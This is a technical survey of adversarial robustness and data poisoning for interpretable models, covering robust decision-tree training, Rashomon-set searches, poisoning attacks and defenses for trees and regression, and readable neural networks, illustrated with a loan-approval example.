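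Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019) introduced this approach as a general method in *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*. They give a similar example with ten points and two features. The split that looks better classifies 80% of the points correctly without an attack but none under attack, while a split on the other feature classifies 70% correctly whatever the attacker does.

It isn't always obvious which side is worse, because most algorithms don't count errors when they choose a split. Many use *Gini impurity*, which for a group with a share p of defaulters is 2p(1 − p). It is 0 if everyone in the group has the same outcome and 0.5 if the outcomes are evenly mixed. The algorithm averages it over the two sides, weighted by their size. With the limit at 40%, the attacker does the most damage by moving five of the six nearby borrowers across and leaving the repayer at 38 in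 place. Both sides are then evenly mixed, so the impurity is 0.5 and the question doesn't help separate repayers from defaulters. Moving all six would leave three repayers and four defaulters below the limit and two repayers and one defaulter above it, with an average impurity of 0.476. With the limit at 35.5%, the attacker can't get the impurity above 0.286, so the robust algorithm chooses that limit.

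There are 2ⁿ ways to distribute n records near the threshold between its two sides, which is too many to try. Chen and colleagues approximate the worst one. TREANT, a 2020 method from Calzavara's group, runs an iterative solver for every split, which is slow but handles many kinds of attackers and scores. GROOT, which Daniël Vos and Sicco Verwer published the same year, efficiently calculates the worst Gini impurity for attackers who can move each feature within a fixed range.

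### Optimizing the whole tree

Like the ordinary algorithm, these methods are all *greedy*, meaning they choose one question at a time. This can fail completely. Suppose people with high incomes repay only large loans and people with low incomes repay only small ones. Neither income nor loan size predicts repayment by itself, so every first question looks useless, even though a tree that used both would predict it perfectly.

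Vos and Verwer (2022), in *Robust Optimal Classification Trees against Adversarial Examples*, avoid the problem by choosing all the questions together. Their method, ROCT, looks for the tree that minimizes

the number of training records that can reach at least one leaf with the wrong answer.

Robust training normally involves two nested problems. The attacker looks for the most damaging change to each record, and the trainer looks for the model that suffers least from these changes. With neural networks, the trainer usually has to run an attack repeatedly during training. A tree gives the same answer to all altered records that end up in the same leaf, so the trainer only needs to consider which leaves each record can reach. Vos and Verwer prove that this turns the two problems into one, which they can give to a general-purpose optimization program.

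They compared the methods on eight data sets with three attack budgets each, and gave each method 30 minutes on one processor core. The last row is the average share of the more common outcome in the data sets, roughly what a tree would score if it always predicted that outcome.

| Method | Average adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary tree | 38.8% |
| TREANT | 69.2% |
| GROOT | 72.6% |
| ROCT | 72.0% |
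| ROCT, starting from GROOT's tree | 73.5% |
| Same answer for everyone | about 66% |

Ordinary trees did far worse than no tree at all. Robust training fixed this, but the best method is still only about seven or eight points better than giving everyone the same answer. (TREANT's figure is too low, because it sometimes ran out of time and Vos and Verwer then scored it as if it had done exactly that.)

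Optimizing the whole tree adds only about one point to GROOT's result, partly because the program often didn't finish. For most data sets, it could prove that it had found the best tree only when the tree asked at most two questions in a row, and for some, up to four. But Vos and Verwer also found that GROOT's trees were usually within 5% of the best adversarial accuracy on the training data. The greedy method can fail badly in theory but rarely does on ordinary data. GROOT is probably the better choice for a lender with a million loans, since ROCT is practical only for a few thousand records. Optimization programs have improved since 2022, so that limit may be somewhat higher now.

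### What robust training does to clean accuracy

Vos and Verwer report only adversarial accuracy. Calzavara and colleagues give both figures for TREANT, along with a lower limit on resilience. These results are for single trees with up to five questions in a row, when the attacker can change one feature by 3% to 20% of its range, depending on the data set.

| Data set | Tree | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy | Resilience (at least) |
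|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | ordinary | 72.1% | 63.6% | 61.7% |
| | TREANT | 67.5% | 63.6% | 63.0% |
| RNA sequences | ordinary | 87.4% | 43.3% | 33.0% |
| | TREANT | 81.0% | 70.3% | 64.1% |
| Breast cancer | ordinary | 95.6% | 91.1% | 87.4% |
| | TREANT | 95.6% | 94.1% | 79.3% |
| Electric motors | ordinary | 100% | 93.3% | 39.9% |
| | TREANT | 100% | 50.1% | 50.1% |

On the RNA data, robust training lowers clean accuracy by about six points and raises adversarial accuracy by 27. On the diabetes data, it lowers clean accuracy by almost five points and doesn't improve adversarial accuracy. On the motor data, it makes adversarial accuracy much worse, although a TREANT tree with seven questions in a row reached 99.9%, with a resilience of at least 99.3%. The lender should therefore calculate a tree's adversarial accuracy after robust training rather than assume that the training worked.

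On the breast cancer data, robust training raised adversarial accuracy by three points but lowered the limit on resilience by eight. Training against a fixed budget protects the records in the file, but it may do so by placing thresholds just beyond the attacker's reach. Among the ten borrowers, the defaulter at 41 misses the 35.5% threshold by only half a point. If he had been at 40, he could have reported 35 and got the loan.

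### When borrowers look too much alike

No method could have classified more than eight of the ten borrowers correctly under attack. The repayer at 38 and the defaulter at 41 can both report 40. A model that uses only this number must give them the same prediction, which will be wrong for one of them. The same is true of the repayer at 39 and the defaulter at 42. The two pairs share no borrower, so every model makes at least two mistakes.

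Vos and Verwer turn this into a general bound. They pair records that have different outcomes and that the attacker can make identical, forming as many pairs as possible without using any record twice. Under attack, every model makes at least one error per pair. An efficient algorithm finds the maximum number of pairs, and the bound applies to neural networks and forests as well as trees. In the example, it allows at most 8 correct predictions out of 10, which the 35.5% limit achieves, so replacing the one-question tree with a black box would not help. More information might, because the defaulter at 41 may no longer be able to pass for the repayer at 38 if the lender also checks tax payments.

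The limit depends heavily on the data. If an attacker can move every feature by 10% of its range, the limit doesn't change for a data set on faults in a printing process, but for one on blood donors, no model can do better than giving everyone the same answer. Vos and Verwer complain that earlier researchers picked budgets arbitrarily, which makes comparisons meaningless if the budget is so large that no model can learn anything or so small that the attacker makes no difference. They chose their own budgets to avoid both extremes. Even so, all the robust methods for which they list individual results scored 64.9% on the diabetes data with all three budgets. That is almost exactly the share of the more common outcome, and the trees are robust mainly because they no longer distinguish between patients.

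### When a small robust model must exist

If borrowers with different outcomes never look alike, there is no such limit. *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation*, a summary by the San Diego machine learning group UCSD ML of a 2021 paper by Moshkovitz, Yang and Chaudhuri, covers the case where any two records with different outcomes differ by at least 2r in some feature, so that an attacker who can move every feature by less than r can't make them identical. An accurate and robust tree then exists, but it may have to be exponentially large.

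For example, suppose the data contains ten yes/no facts about each borrower, and only borrowers with an even number of yeses repay. Any two borrowers with different outcomes differ completely in at least one fact, so they are well separated. But the tree has to check all ten facts on every path, so it needs 1,024 leaves, which is too many to be readable.

Moshkovitz and colleagues therefore make a stronger assumption, that a weighted sum of the features separates the outcomes with some room to spare. Write y = 1 for borrowers who repaid and y = −1 for those who defaulted. There must be weights w, whose absolute values add up to 1, such that

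y · (w₁x₁ + … + w_d·x_d) ≥ γ

for every record. The number γ is the *margin*. Under this assumption, at least one single question about one feature always does better than guessing. Their algorithm, BBM-RS, adds such questions one at a time and gives each a small whole number of points. To get an accuracy of 1 − ε, it needs a number of questions proportional to at most

(1/γ²) · log(1/ε).

To make the model robust, the algorithm first moves every training record a little toward the other class. It then chooses questions so that moving a record back can only make the answer safer. If the model classifies the moved record correctly, it also classifies the original correctly, along with any version the attacker can produce within that distance. This uses up part of the margin, because moving every feature by a distance t can reduce the weighted sum by t. Halving the margin can make the model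 four times as long.

The result is a points score, not an ordinary tree. It can be written as a tree with the same question at every node on a level, but a score with six questions could need 64 leaves. So the theorem guarantees a short robust score, but not a small robust tree of the usual kind.

Moshkovitz and colleagues tested BBM-RS on 13 data sets. The summary covers four, and none of them meets the theorem's assumption. The theorem requires a linear classifier that is right about every training record, but the best ones they found were right about 77% to 97% of the records. Each entry in the table below gives the accuracy on new data, the average size of the smallest successful attack on correctly classified records, and the rounded number of different conditions a reader has to take in. The robust tree is the one by Chen and colleagues.

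| Data set | Ordinary tree | Robust tree | BBM-RS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (who has a high income) | 83%, 0.50, 414 | 83%, 0.50, 288 | 81%, 0.50, 6 |
| Breast cancer | 94%, 0.23, 15 | 94%, 0.29, 7 | 96%, 0.27, 11 |
| Diabetes | 74%, 0.08, 31 | 73%, 0.08, 28 | 65%, 0.15, 2 |
| Heart disease | 76%, 0.23, 20 | 79%, 0.31, 14 | 82%, 0.32, 10 |

On heart disease, BBM-RS was the most accurate of these models, the hardest to fool and the shortest. On the income data, a model with six conditions was as robust as one with 414, and two percentage points less accurate. The diabetes score is again no more accurate than giving everyone the same answer, which explains why it looks so robust. Short scores are not always robust. LCPA, another algorithm for points scores, had 82% accuracy on the income data with 15 conditions, but the average successful attack changed the input by only 0.12.

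The robust tree by Chen and colleagues lost at most one point of accuracy compared with the ordinary tree, and gained three points on the heart disease data. It was harder to fool on two of the four data sets and no different on the other two. Together with TREANT's results, this suggests that robust training often sacrifices little accuracy, but how much it helps is hard to predict.

### Picking a robust tree from the Rashomon set

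The lender can also list the trees that are nearly as accurate as the best one and keep the most robust of them, instead of training a robust tree. *The Rashomon Set Has It All* (Hsu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tests this idea for small decision trees on seven measures of trustworthiness, covering robustness, fairness, stability and privacy. The list almost always contained a tree that matched or beat methods designed for the measure being tested. But each measure had its own search, so the most robust tree may not be the fairest.

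This is consistent with the later finding by Hsu and colleagues that nearly every near-optimal tree loses at least 60 points when an attacker can flip one yes/no feature. A tree can be as robust as the best specialized method and still be easy to fool if the specialized methods are easy to fool too. When records with different outcomes look alike, those pairs limit the robustness that any search or training method can achieve.

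Searching the set is practical if it isn't too large. If it takes a millisecond to calculate a tree's adversarial accuracy, a lender can check a million trees in 17 minutes, but a trillion would take about 32 years. *Efficient Rashomon Set Approximation for Decision Trees*, a 2026 paper, notes that computing the set still requires immense memory, even for small trees. But the lender has to compute it only once and can then use it for any attack budget, whereas robust training has to start again when the budget changes.

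### Switching trees after an attack

If applicants have learned to understate their debts, the lender can also switch to an equally accurate tree from the set that relies on savings and late payments. Hsu and colleagues call this *reactive robustness*. The lender doesn't need to understand the attack, but the new tree has to classify the altered applications differently from the old one, or it will make the same mistakes. Moving the debt limit from 40% to 38%, for example, would achieve little.

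For linear models, the benefit depends on the angle between the old model's weights and the new model's. Suppose an attacker moves every applicant a straight-line distance e in the direction that hurts the old model most. If the new model's weights have length 1 (the square root of the sum of their squares), its scores move by e times the cosine of the angle. The attack has half its full effect on the new model at 60 degrees and none at 90 degrees.

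Hsu and colleagues tested the idea on six data sets, using about 100,000 to 1.5 million trees for each. They altered the records to fool the best tree, then gave the altered records to all the other trees. Trees that disagreed more with the best tree on the original records tended to do better on the altered ones. The rank correlation was positive on all six data sets and above 0.7 on four. On the other two, the trees were probably less diverse.

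In the experiment with images, switching models recovered only about a third of the accuracy lost to an attack. The experiment used ten concept bottleneck models, neural networks that first predict named human concepts (such as whether an animal has stripes) and then compute the answer from those alone. Accuracy was 97% on clean images. The attack reduced the targeted model's accuracy to 44%, while the other nine averaged 62% on the same altered images. These models share most of their network, so they may have more weaknesses in common than separate trees would.

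This assumes that the attacker doesn't adapt. Someone who can read the new tree can attack it directly, and it is probably about as fragile as the old one. Switching helps mainly against attackers who take longer to adapt to the new tree than the lender takes to replace it. A fraud ring that has already printed a thousand forged payslips could take a long time, but an applicant who reads the rules on the lender's website can adapt in a few minutes.

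An attacker who has seen several trees might also look for changes that fool all of them at once, so that switching among them wouldn't help. Hsu and colleagues tried this with up to ten trees, which they chose to differ as much as possible. As they added trees, the best, average and worst accuracy among the trees on the altered records all rose, presumably because few changes work against ten different trees. Attacking only the best tree did more damage to that tree but less to the group. These results come from samples of 100 records. An attacker could also aim to fool most of the trees instead of all, which should be easier.

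The lender could also combine the trees by majority vote. Hsu and colleagues prove that such a vote is hard to fool if each tree is wrong less than half the time under attack and the trees' mistakes are nearly independent. But many trees combined this way are a forest, so the lender would have a black box again.

### What the spare trees reveal

Each tree the lender releases also reveals something about the borrowers in its training data. A single small tree reveals little. Hsu and colleagues prove that the information it contains about the training data grows at most in proportion to its number of leaves times the logarithm of the number of features. But each additional tree summarizes the same records differently, and an attacker can combine the summaries to narrow down what the records could be.

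To measure this, they trained trees on 100 records, then used an existing program to reconstruct the training data from up to 200 of those trees. The reconstruction became more accurate as they added trees. It was also more accurate with trees that differed as much as possible than with trees that resembled the best one, and even more accurate with trees spaced evenly across the set. The differences between trees that make switching useful therefore also help an attacker reconstruct the data.

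The lender can limit the damage by keeping its spare trees secret, as Hsu and colleagues recommend, but then outsiders can't inspect them. They also suggest that the lender stop releasing trees when the reconstruction error has fallen 35% below a baseline for the data set, or earlier if more trees would add little robustness. They stress that 35% is only an illustration. On the diabetes data, the privacy limit would allow 120 trees, but the gains in robustness level off at 12. On the FICO credit data, the limit is 6 trees and the gains level off at 4. On COMPAS, robustness keeps improving up to about 7 trees, but the privacy limit is 2, so under that limit a court that publishes every tree it uses could switch only once. All these numbers would probably be different for files with more than 100 records.

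## Poisoned training data

Robust training and certificates against false application forms help only if nobody has tampered with the lender's past records. An attacker who can change those records can change the model trained on them, which may then make more errors and may also rely on different facts. People read a rule list to learn which facts matter, so a switch in the list from debt to late payments harms them even if the error barely rises.

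### Three false labels in a hundred

Suppose a lender picks between two rules by counting their errors on 100 past applicants. Rule A, which refuses anyone whose debt exceeds 40% of income, makes 10 errors. Rule B, which refuses anyone with two or more late payments, makes 14, so the lender picks A. An attacker then finds three applicants whom A gets right and B gets wrong, and flips their recorded outcomes. On the altered records A makes 13 errors and B makes 11, so the lender picks B.

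Such applicants must exist, because B makes 14 errors and can share at most 10 with A, which leaves at least four that only B makes. Each flip narrows the gap between the rules by two errors, so two flips produce a tie and a third puts B ahead. An attacker who can only add records would need five, because each added record narrows the gap by one.

The calculation assumes that each rule's predictions stay fixed. A real learning algorithm might move the debt limit to 43% after the flips, or choose a third rule the attacker hadn't considered, so the attacker would have to rerun the algorithm to be sure of the result.

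The lender's error on the true outcomes has risen from 10% to 14%, and the model no longer uses debt. But the lender sees only the altered records, on which the error has risen from 10% to 11%, and that could easily be chance. The attack takes few flips because B was already nearly as good as A. A large Rashomon set contains many models this close to the best one, so a few flips may be enough to change which facts the model uses.

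### Trees and forests

An algorithm that learns a decision tree chooses each question using the records that reach that point in the tree. The first question depends on all the records, so one flipped label rarely changes it. A question further down may depend on only 25 records, and one flipped label can easily change it. Poisoned data therefore tends to alter the lower branches rather than the top of the tree.

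*Timber! Poisoning Decision Trees* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and Vettori, 2024) presents an attack based on this observation. The attacker knows the training data and the algorithm, and may flip a fixed number of labels. Trying every set of 10 labels in a file of 1,000 would mean testing about 2.6 × 10²³ combinations, so the attacker flips one label at a time, always the one that reduces accuracy the most. Even this can require training 2.5 million trees to make 500 flips in a file of 5,000. The attack, called Timber, saves time by calculating which questions in the tree a flip would change and retraining only the part below them. On the largest data set, it finished in under two hours, while the same search with full retraining hadn't finished after ten.

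Calzavara and colleagues designed the Timber attack for single trees but ran all their experiments on random forests of 7 to 15 trees. The table shows the results when Timber flipped 10% of the training labels. The last two columns give the F1 score with each of two defenses.

| Data set | Accuracy | F1 score | F1 with relabeling | F1 with voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk2 (molecules) | 0.96 → 0.88 | 0.88 → 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
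| Wine | 0.99 → 0.86 | 0.98 → 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Spambase (emails) | 0.94 → 0.81 | 0.92 → 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Breast cancer | 0.96 → 0.71 | 0.97 → 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

The attacker flipped 10% of all labels but chose only positive cases, so the share of positive cases relabeled was higher than 10%. In the molecule data, the rarer class makes up 15% of the records. If that is the positive class, as seems likely from the scores, the attacker relabeled about two thirds of it. This would explain why the F1 score more than halved while accuracy fell by only eight points.

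The relabeling defense gives a record the label of its nearest neighbors if enough of them agree. The voting defense trains up to 40 forests on small parts of the data and takes a majority vote. If the parts didn't overlap, one flipped label could change only one vote, so a majority of 30 to 10 would survive nine flips. Even with the best settings for the defender, each defense recovered about 0.15 in F1 score on average and left a loss of about 0.16. The voting defense also removes any readability the model had, because a person can't follow how 40 forests reach their votes.

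It is unclear whether a single readable tree would lose more accuracy than these forests. A forest should be harder to poison, because a flipped label has to change several trees' votes before it changes a prediction. But the maximum depth of the trees in this experiment ranged from 7 to 20 questions, depending on the data. A readable tree with a depth of four or five has fewer of the deep questions that are easiest to change.

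### Linear regression and warfarin doses

Training a linear model to predict a quantity usually minimizes the squared errors, so a record that is twice as far off counts four times as much, and a few extreme records can change the weights substantially. In *Manipulating Machine Learning*, Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018) measured this effect by attacking *ridge regression*, which penalizes squared weights, and *LASSO*, which penalizes absolute weights and so sets many of them to zero. The models predicted house prices, interest rates on loans, and doses of the blood thinner warfarin. The attacker could add false records, up to a poisoning rate of 20%.

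Their strongest attack shifts the features and outcomes of the false records step by step, in whichever direction raises the model's error most. A simpler attack draws false records with the same averages and correlations as the real data, then pushes their values to the extremes. It was usually somewhat less effective, but it takes a fraction of a second and only requires the attacker to query the model.

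With 20% poison, the strongest attack changed the predicted warfarin doses as follows.

| Share of patients | Change in dose with LASSO (at least) | Change in dose with ridge (at least) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 37% | 32% |
| 75% | 93% | 88% |
| 50% | 139% | 151% |
| 25% | 224% | 274% |
| 10% | 359% | 460% |

A dose can't fall by more than 100%, so half the patients would get more than double their original dose. A 139% rise would take a patient on the median dose of 30 mg a week to about 72 mg. With 8% poisoned data, half the doses still changed by at least 75%.

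The data set was small for the number of features, which probably made the attack easier. Jagielski and colleagues trained on a third of their 1,400 patients, with 167 features, so a poisoning rate of 8% amounts to roughly 40 invented patients. The attacks did less damage to the loan model. Real interest rates already scatter widely around a linear prediction, and false records stand out less and shift the model less when the real ones are spread out too.

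The same paper introduces a defense called TRIM, which repeatedly fits the model and sets aside the records that fit worst. For example, a model might predict the average dose for every patient. Five real patients took 28, 29, 30, 31 and 32 mg, and an attacker has added a fake record of 90 mg. TRIM starts by fitting the model to five records chosen at random. If it happens to leave out the 32, the average is 41.6. Of all six records, the 90 is farthest from this average, so TRIM drops it and refits the model to the other five. The average is now 30 and the 90 is still the farthest from it, so TRIM stops.

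In the experiments, TRIM kept the squared error within 1% of what it was without poison. Older methods for handling outliers did badly because the false records resembled ordinary ones. On the house prices, one such method, Huber regression, which limits the influence of large errors, more than tripled the poisoned ridge model's error compared with no defense. However, TRIM requires the defender to estimate how many records are false. With 20% poison, the squared error on at least 80% of the honest records is provably at most 1.25 times the original error if TRIM finds the best possible subset, but it may not find it. The attacks in the experiments were aimed at ordinary regression, so an attacker who knew about TRIM might do better.

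In *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*, Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020) later tested another defense on 26 data sets. They report that it effectively mitigated earlier attacks and their own new black-box attack.

### Steering the choice of features

LASSO is popular as a readable method because it gives nonzero weights to only a short list of features. In *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?*, Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2015) tried to corrupt this list. They trained models on 300 files to detect malicious PDFs by counting 114 keywords. The attacker added up to 75 files, or 20% of the resulting training set, with keyword counts adjusted to make the model as inaccurate as possible. LASSO's error rose from 2% to 20%, and ridge regression did slightly better.

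The features changed much sooner than the error did. Xiao and colleagues identified the 30 keywords with the largest weights before and after the attack, and compared the overlap with chance. Two random sets of 30 out of 114 keywords share about eight on average. With less than 5% poison, about 15 files, LASSO's new list overlapped with the old one hardly more than a random list would, so an analyst could have learned almost nothing from it about what malicious files look like.

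They conclude that an attacker can control the selection almost arbitrarily, but the experiment shows only that the attacker can scramble the list, not put chosen keywords on it. *A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks* (2020) gives better support for the claim that an attacker can steer the selection. It proves that for some problems, LASSO leaves out an "unstable" feature that a few false records could bring in. An attacker who sees the data can find and exploit that feature, while one who doesn't will fail with high probability.

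Keeping the training data secret may therefore help, but it didn't in the PDF experiment, where the attack worked about equally well when the attacker had only a different sample of 300 files from the same source. The proof concerns a specially constructed problem, so the experiment is probably the better guide to ordinary data.

Ridge regression's choice of features changed less than LASSO's. Xiao and colleagues suggest this is because ridge spreads the weight over more features, which reduces the influence of any single record. Penalties like LASSO's make models stable against random noise, which mostly cancels out, but an attacker's records all push in the same direction. As with evasion, a short list of features gives the attacker fewer things to change.

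### More complex models and black boxes

Strong regularization, like a short list of features, makes a model simpler. Demontis and colleagues compared strongly and weakly regularized versions of the same models under poisoning, as they did for evasion. The models again classified images as eights or nines, this time after training on 500 images, to which the attacker could add up to 125 poisoned ones. For all four algorithms they attacked directly (two kinds of SVM, logistic regression and ridge regression), the strongly regularized version was harder to poison. A second experiment, using photographs of faces and 5% poisoned data, gave the same result, except that the difference for logistic regression could have been due to chance.

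This is consistent with the finding about LASSO, because both results depend on how far one record can move the weights. A strong penalty on squared weights limits that movement for every feature. Selecting a few features concentrates the record's influence on them, and if a feature is near the cutoff for selection, one record can determine whether the model includes it.

Demontis and colleagues also trained random forests and neural networks on poisoned data made for the simpler models. They had prepared the poison using an *attacker's copy*, a model that the attacker trains on similar data to plan attacks. The forests were quite robust, and so were the networks when the copy was a strongly regularized linear model. They suggest that a large model can memorize a few odd images without changing its predictions for the rest. If so, black boxes would have an advantage over readable models,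 which lack this spare capacity.

But the poison was designed for other models. In 2019, Demontis and colleagues knew of no poisoning attack on forests, and they regarded efficiently poisoning a neural network to lower its overall accuracy as an unsolved problem. Timber has since shown that forests lose a lot of accuracy to an attack that takes their structure into account, so they looked robust in 2019 partly because the attack wasn't designed for them. Against neural networks, attackers have had more success with backdoors, which leave overall accuracy intact.

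These experiments suggest that some black boxes tolerate some kinds of poisoning well. They don't show how an additive model or a short tree would compare with those black boxes under attacks tailored to each model. The comparison of TabPFN with XGBoost doesn't show this either, because it included no readable model.

### Proving that false records made no difference

Suppose the lender suspects that somebody has added up to ten false records to its file but doesn't know which ones. The honest file is then the current file minus at most ten records. If the lender removed each possible set of up to ten records in turn, learned a new tree each time, and found that every tree refused a particular applicant, it would have a certificate against poisoning, which is a proof that she would have been refused without the false records too.

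Learning a separate tree for every possible set of removed records is infeasible, since removing ten records from 1,000 gives about 10²³ trees. Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2019), in *Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees*, found a way to consider all of them together. They illustrate it with 13 points, each with a number and a color, white or black. The best question for splitting the points is whether the number is at most 10. Nine points pass, seven white and two black, and the other four are all black. The tree therefore classifies the number 5 as white.

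Would it still do so if up to two of the 13 points were false? There are 92 ways to remove at most two points (78 pairs, 13 single points, and removing nothing). Instead of learning 92 trees, the method works with ranges:

1. For each possible question, it calculates the best and worst score the question could have after the removals, and keeps every question that might come out on top. Here "at most 10" remains a best question whatever is removed.
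2. It follows only the branch that the input takes, since the rest of the tree can't affect the answer.
3. It calculates the range of outcomes at the end of the branch. Removing both black points would leave seven white ones out of seven, and removing two white points would leave five out of seven.

White has a majority of at least 71% in every case, so the answer has a certificate.

Drews and colleagues tested this method on images of handwritten ones and sevens. In one favorable example, an image of a seven, they proved in 90 seconds that the tree would give the same answer even if up to 192 of the training images had come from an attacker. Checking every possible tree individually would have required training roughly 10⁴³² trees. The method fails to certify some safe answers because its ranges can include combinations that no actual set of removals would produce.

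A certificate of this kind covers records that an attacker added, but not labels that an attacker flipped. Deleting a flipped record doesn't restore the honest file, which contains that record with its true label. So the certificate would not protect the lender against Timber or the three flips in the example with 100 applicants. It also applies to only one answer at a time, so the rules elsewhere in the tree may have changed completely.

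### What happens to the set of good models

Hsu and colleagues prove a guarantee that does cover flipped labels, but for the Rashomon set and not for any one model. Suppose an attacker changes K of n records in any way. A model that was within a tolerance of θ of the best one is then still within

θ + 2K/n

of the new best one. The reason is simple. Changing K records can raise a model's share of errors by at most K/n and lower the best model's by at most K/n, so the gap between them grows by at most 2K/n. A penalty for the number of rules doesn't affect this, since it doesn't depend on the data.

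The example with 100 applicants reaches this limit exactly. The attack took A from four points better than B to two points worse, a change of six points, which is 2 × 3/100.

The theorem also limits the damage to accuracy. If the learner always finds the model with the fewest errors, then after K changes its error on the original records is at most 2K/n above the best possible. In the example, the limit was six points and the actual loss was four. Ordinary algorithms for trees and forests don't search for the model with the fewest errors, so the theorem doesn't guarantee this limit for them. When Timber flipped 10% of the labels in the breast cancer data, the forest lost 25 points on new data, while an exact learner could lose at most 20 on its training records.

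Hsu and colleagues also changed records in four data sets and recomputed the sets of near-optimal trees, with the tolerance increased by 2K/n. With 2% of the records changed, the sets were nearly identical. With 6% changed, more than 80% of the trees remained. (The theorem implies that all of them should remain, so they presumably counted the overlap more strictly.) They argue that this is reassuring for an auditor, because repeating the search on slightly different data yields much the same pool of models. But changing 6% of the records adds 12 points to the tolerance. A tolerance of two points would become 14, and few lenders would call a model 14 points worse than the best one near-optimal.

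The theorem also doesn't protect the one model that the lender uses. It guarantees that the original model stays in the Rashomon set, but the lender picks the model with the highest score, and flipping very few labels can change which one that is. The loan list classified about 82% of the lender's records correctly, and the shorter list without the late-payments rule about 80.5%. If the score drops by one percentage point for each rule, the full list is ahead by only half a point, or five errors in a file of 1,000. Suppose an attacker picks three defaulters whom only the late-payments rule refuses and changes their records to "repaid". The shorter list then scores a tenth of a point higher than the full one. If no other list does better, the lender drops the late-payments rule, and borrower C can get a loan by reporting an income of 30.

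## Neural networks built to be readable

Rule lists and additive models are of little use for photographs or sound, so people who want a readable model for such data usually build a readable part into a neural network. A concept bottleneck model, for example, computes its answer from named concepts, such as the "irregular border" of a skin lesion. A prototype network classifies an input by its similarity to stored parts of training examples.

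### Three stages, two of them readable

Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Birds look like cars*, describe both kinds of network as a chain of three functions:

z = f(x), p = g(z), answer = the class with the highest score in h(p).

Here x is the image. The *encoder* f is a large neural network, often first trained on other pictures, that turns the pixels into a list of unnamed numbers z. The second stage, g, turns z into the readable layer p, which has one number per concept or prototype. The last stage, h, is usually a weighted sum of the numbers in p.

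A model that rates the emotion in music shows how little of such a network a person can read. Its encoder processes a spectrogram, a picture of which frequencies sound when. The readable layer has seven numbers for qualities such as melodiousness and dissonance. The last stage turns these into ratings for eight emotions, using 56 weights, few enough for a person to read. If a clip scores 0.8 for melodiousness, and melodiousness has a weight of 0.5 for tenderness, a listener can see that melodiousness adds 0.4 to the tenderness rating. She can also judge by ear whether the clip is melodious. But the reason for the 0.8 lies in the encoder, which is as unreadable as any other large network.

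This is like a lender who decides with the loan list but has a neural network guess each applicant's income and debt from a photograph of her house. Everyone could read the list, but a dishonest applicant would ignore it and repaint her house to change the network's guesses.

The readable layer of a prototype network is harder to check. In ProtoViT, a recent design for images, each prototype consists of up to four small patches from training photographs. The network finds the best-matching patches in the new image and adds up their similarities. Each similarity is the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers produced by the encoder, so a perfect match of four patches scores 4. One ProtoViT for 200 bird species has 2,000 prototypes, so its last stage can have up to 400,000 weights. Training sets many of them close to zero, but the rest are still too many to read quickly.

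The opaque encoder also means that the lender can no longer calculate exactly how easy the model is to fool, as it could with a small model. The lender can still calculate the smallest concept change that would flip the answer in the last stage, but the attacker changes the image's pixels. Suppose the encoder and the concept layer together turn an image change of size s into a concept change of at most L × s. If the answer flips after a concept change of 0.5, the attacker has to change the image by at least 0.5/L, which is 0.05 when L = 10. For a large network, the exact L is impractical to calculate and a safe estimate may be far too high, so in practice researchers go back to testing the model with attacks.

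### What the readable layer costs

Developers often claim that these networks are as accurate as ordinary ones. The prototype networks that Baniecki and Biecek trained correctly classified 84.5% to 87.2% of bird photographs, 86% to 88% of skin lesions and 81% to 83% of bone X-rays. Hsu and colleagues' concept models reached 97% on animals. But neither paper gives the score of an ordinary network on the same images, so these results don't show how much the readable layer reduces accuracy.

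*Are Inherently Interpretable Models More Robust?* (Hoedt, Flexer and Widmer, 2025) directly compares several versions of the music emotion model, trained on 360 film soundtrack excerpts that experts had rated for emotions such as anger and tenderness. One version was an ordinary black box. Another had the same seven-number layer as the concept model, but its training did not assign meanings to the seven numbers. The study also included versions of both black boxes made by *adversarial training*, which adds attacked examples to the training data. The table gives the average correlation between predictions and expert ratings on unaltered test clips, over ten training runs.

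| Model | Clean correlation | Loss under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Black box | 0.73 | large |
| Black box with seven unnamed numbers | 0.70 | large |
| Concept model | 0.67 | small |
| Black box, adversarially trained | 0.67 | small |
| Seven unnamed numbers, adversarially trained | 0.66 | small |

Reducing the music to seven numbers lowered the score by 0.03, and requiring those numbers to mean something lowered it by another 0.03. The average error stayed between 0.10 and 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. The original model's developers had reported a gap of only 0.01, measured on the clips they used to monitor training. Hoedt and colleagues used separate test clips, and they think this explains most of the difference.

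Concept models also need people to label the concepts, work that accuracy figures don't reflect. A popular collection of 11,788 bird photographs comes with 312 yes/no attributes per image, or about 3.7 million labels. Prototype networks need only each bird's species name. According to Baniecki and Biecek, some newer concept models avoid the labeling by generating the list of concepts automatically.

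### Evidence that concepts make networks harder to fool

Hoedt and colleagues attacked all five models by shifting the spectrogram in up to 1,000 steps, each in the direction that raised the error most. No value in the spectrogram could change by more than 0.001 in total. The two black boxes lost the most accuracy, by amounts that varied a lot between training runs. The concept model lost far less and came close to the adversarially trained models, although its training included no attacked clips. It also took less computation to train, because adversarial training needs a new attack on the training data every few rounds.

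The seven-number black box has the same structure as the concept model, so the narrow layer can't be what made the concept model robust. The difference must come from training that layer on musicians' ratings, but those ratings also gave the concept model information that the black boxes didn't get. Hoedt and colleagues didn't test whether the readable layer matters or only the extra data. They could have done so by training a black box to predict the same ratings as a side task, without basing its answer on them.

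There are other reasons not to generalize from this result. It concerns one task and one method of attack, and a different attack might find weaknesses in the concept model that this one missed. The attacks also pushed some of the models' outputs far outside the 0-to-1 scale of the ratings. Anyone using the models could limit outputs to that scale, which would reduce the measured losses, perhaps most for the black boxes. The attacks were also probably audible, since their noise was somewhat louder than noise that listeners in earlier work found moderately perceptible.

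Hoedt and colleagues report that both differences between the concept model and a black box are highly significant (t(359) = 13.04 and 12.10). The 359 degrees of freedom suggest that they counted 36 test clips in each of ten training runs as 360 separate observations. The ten results for one clip aren't independent, because the music and ratings are the same every time. The test therefore makes the result look more certain than it is, though the gap in their plots is large enough that it probably isn't due to chance.

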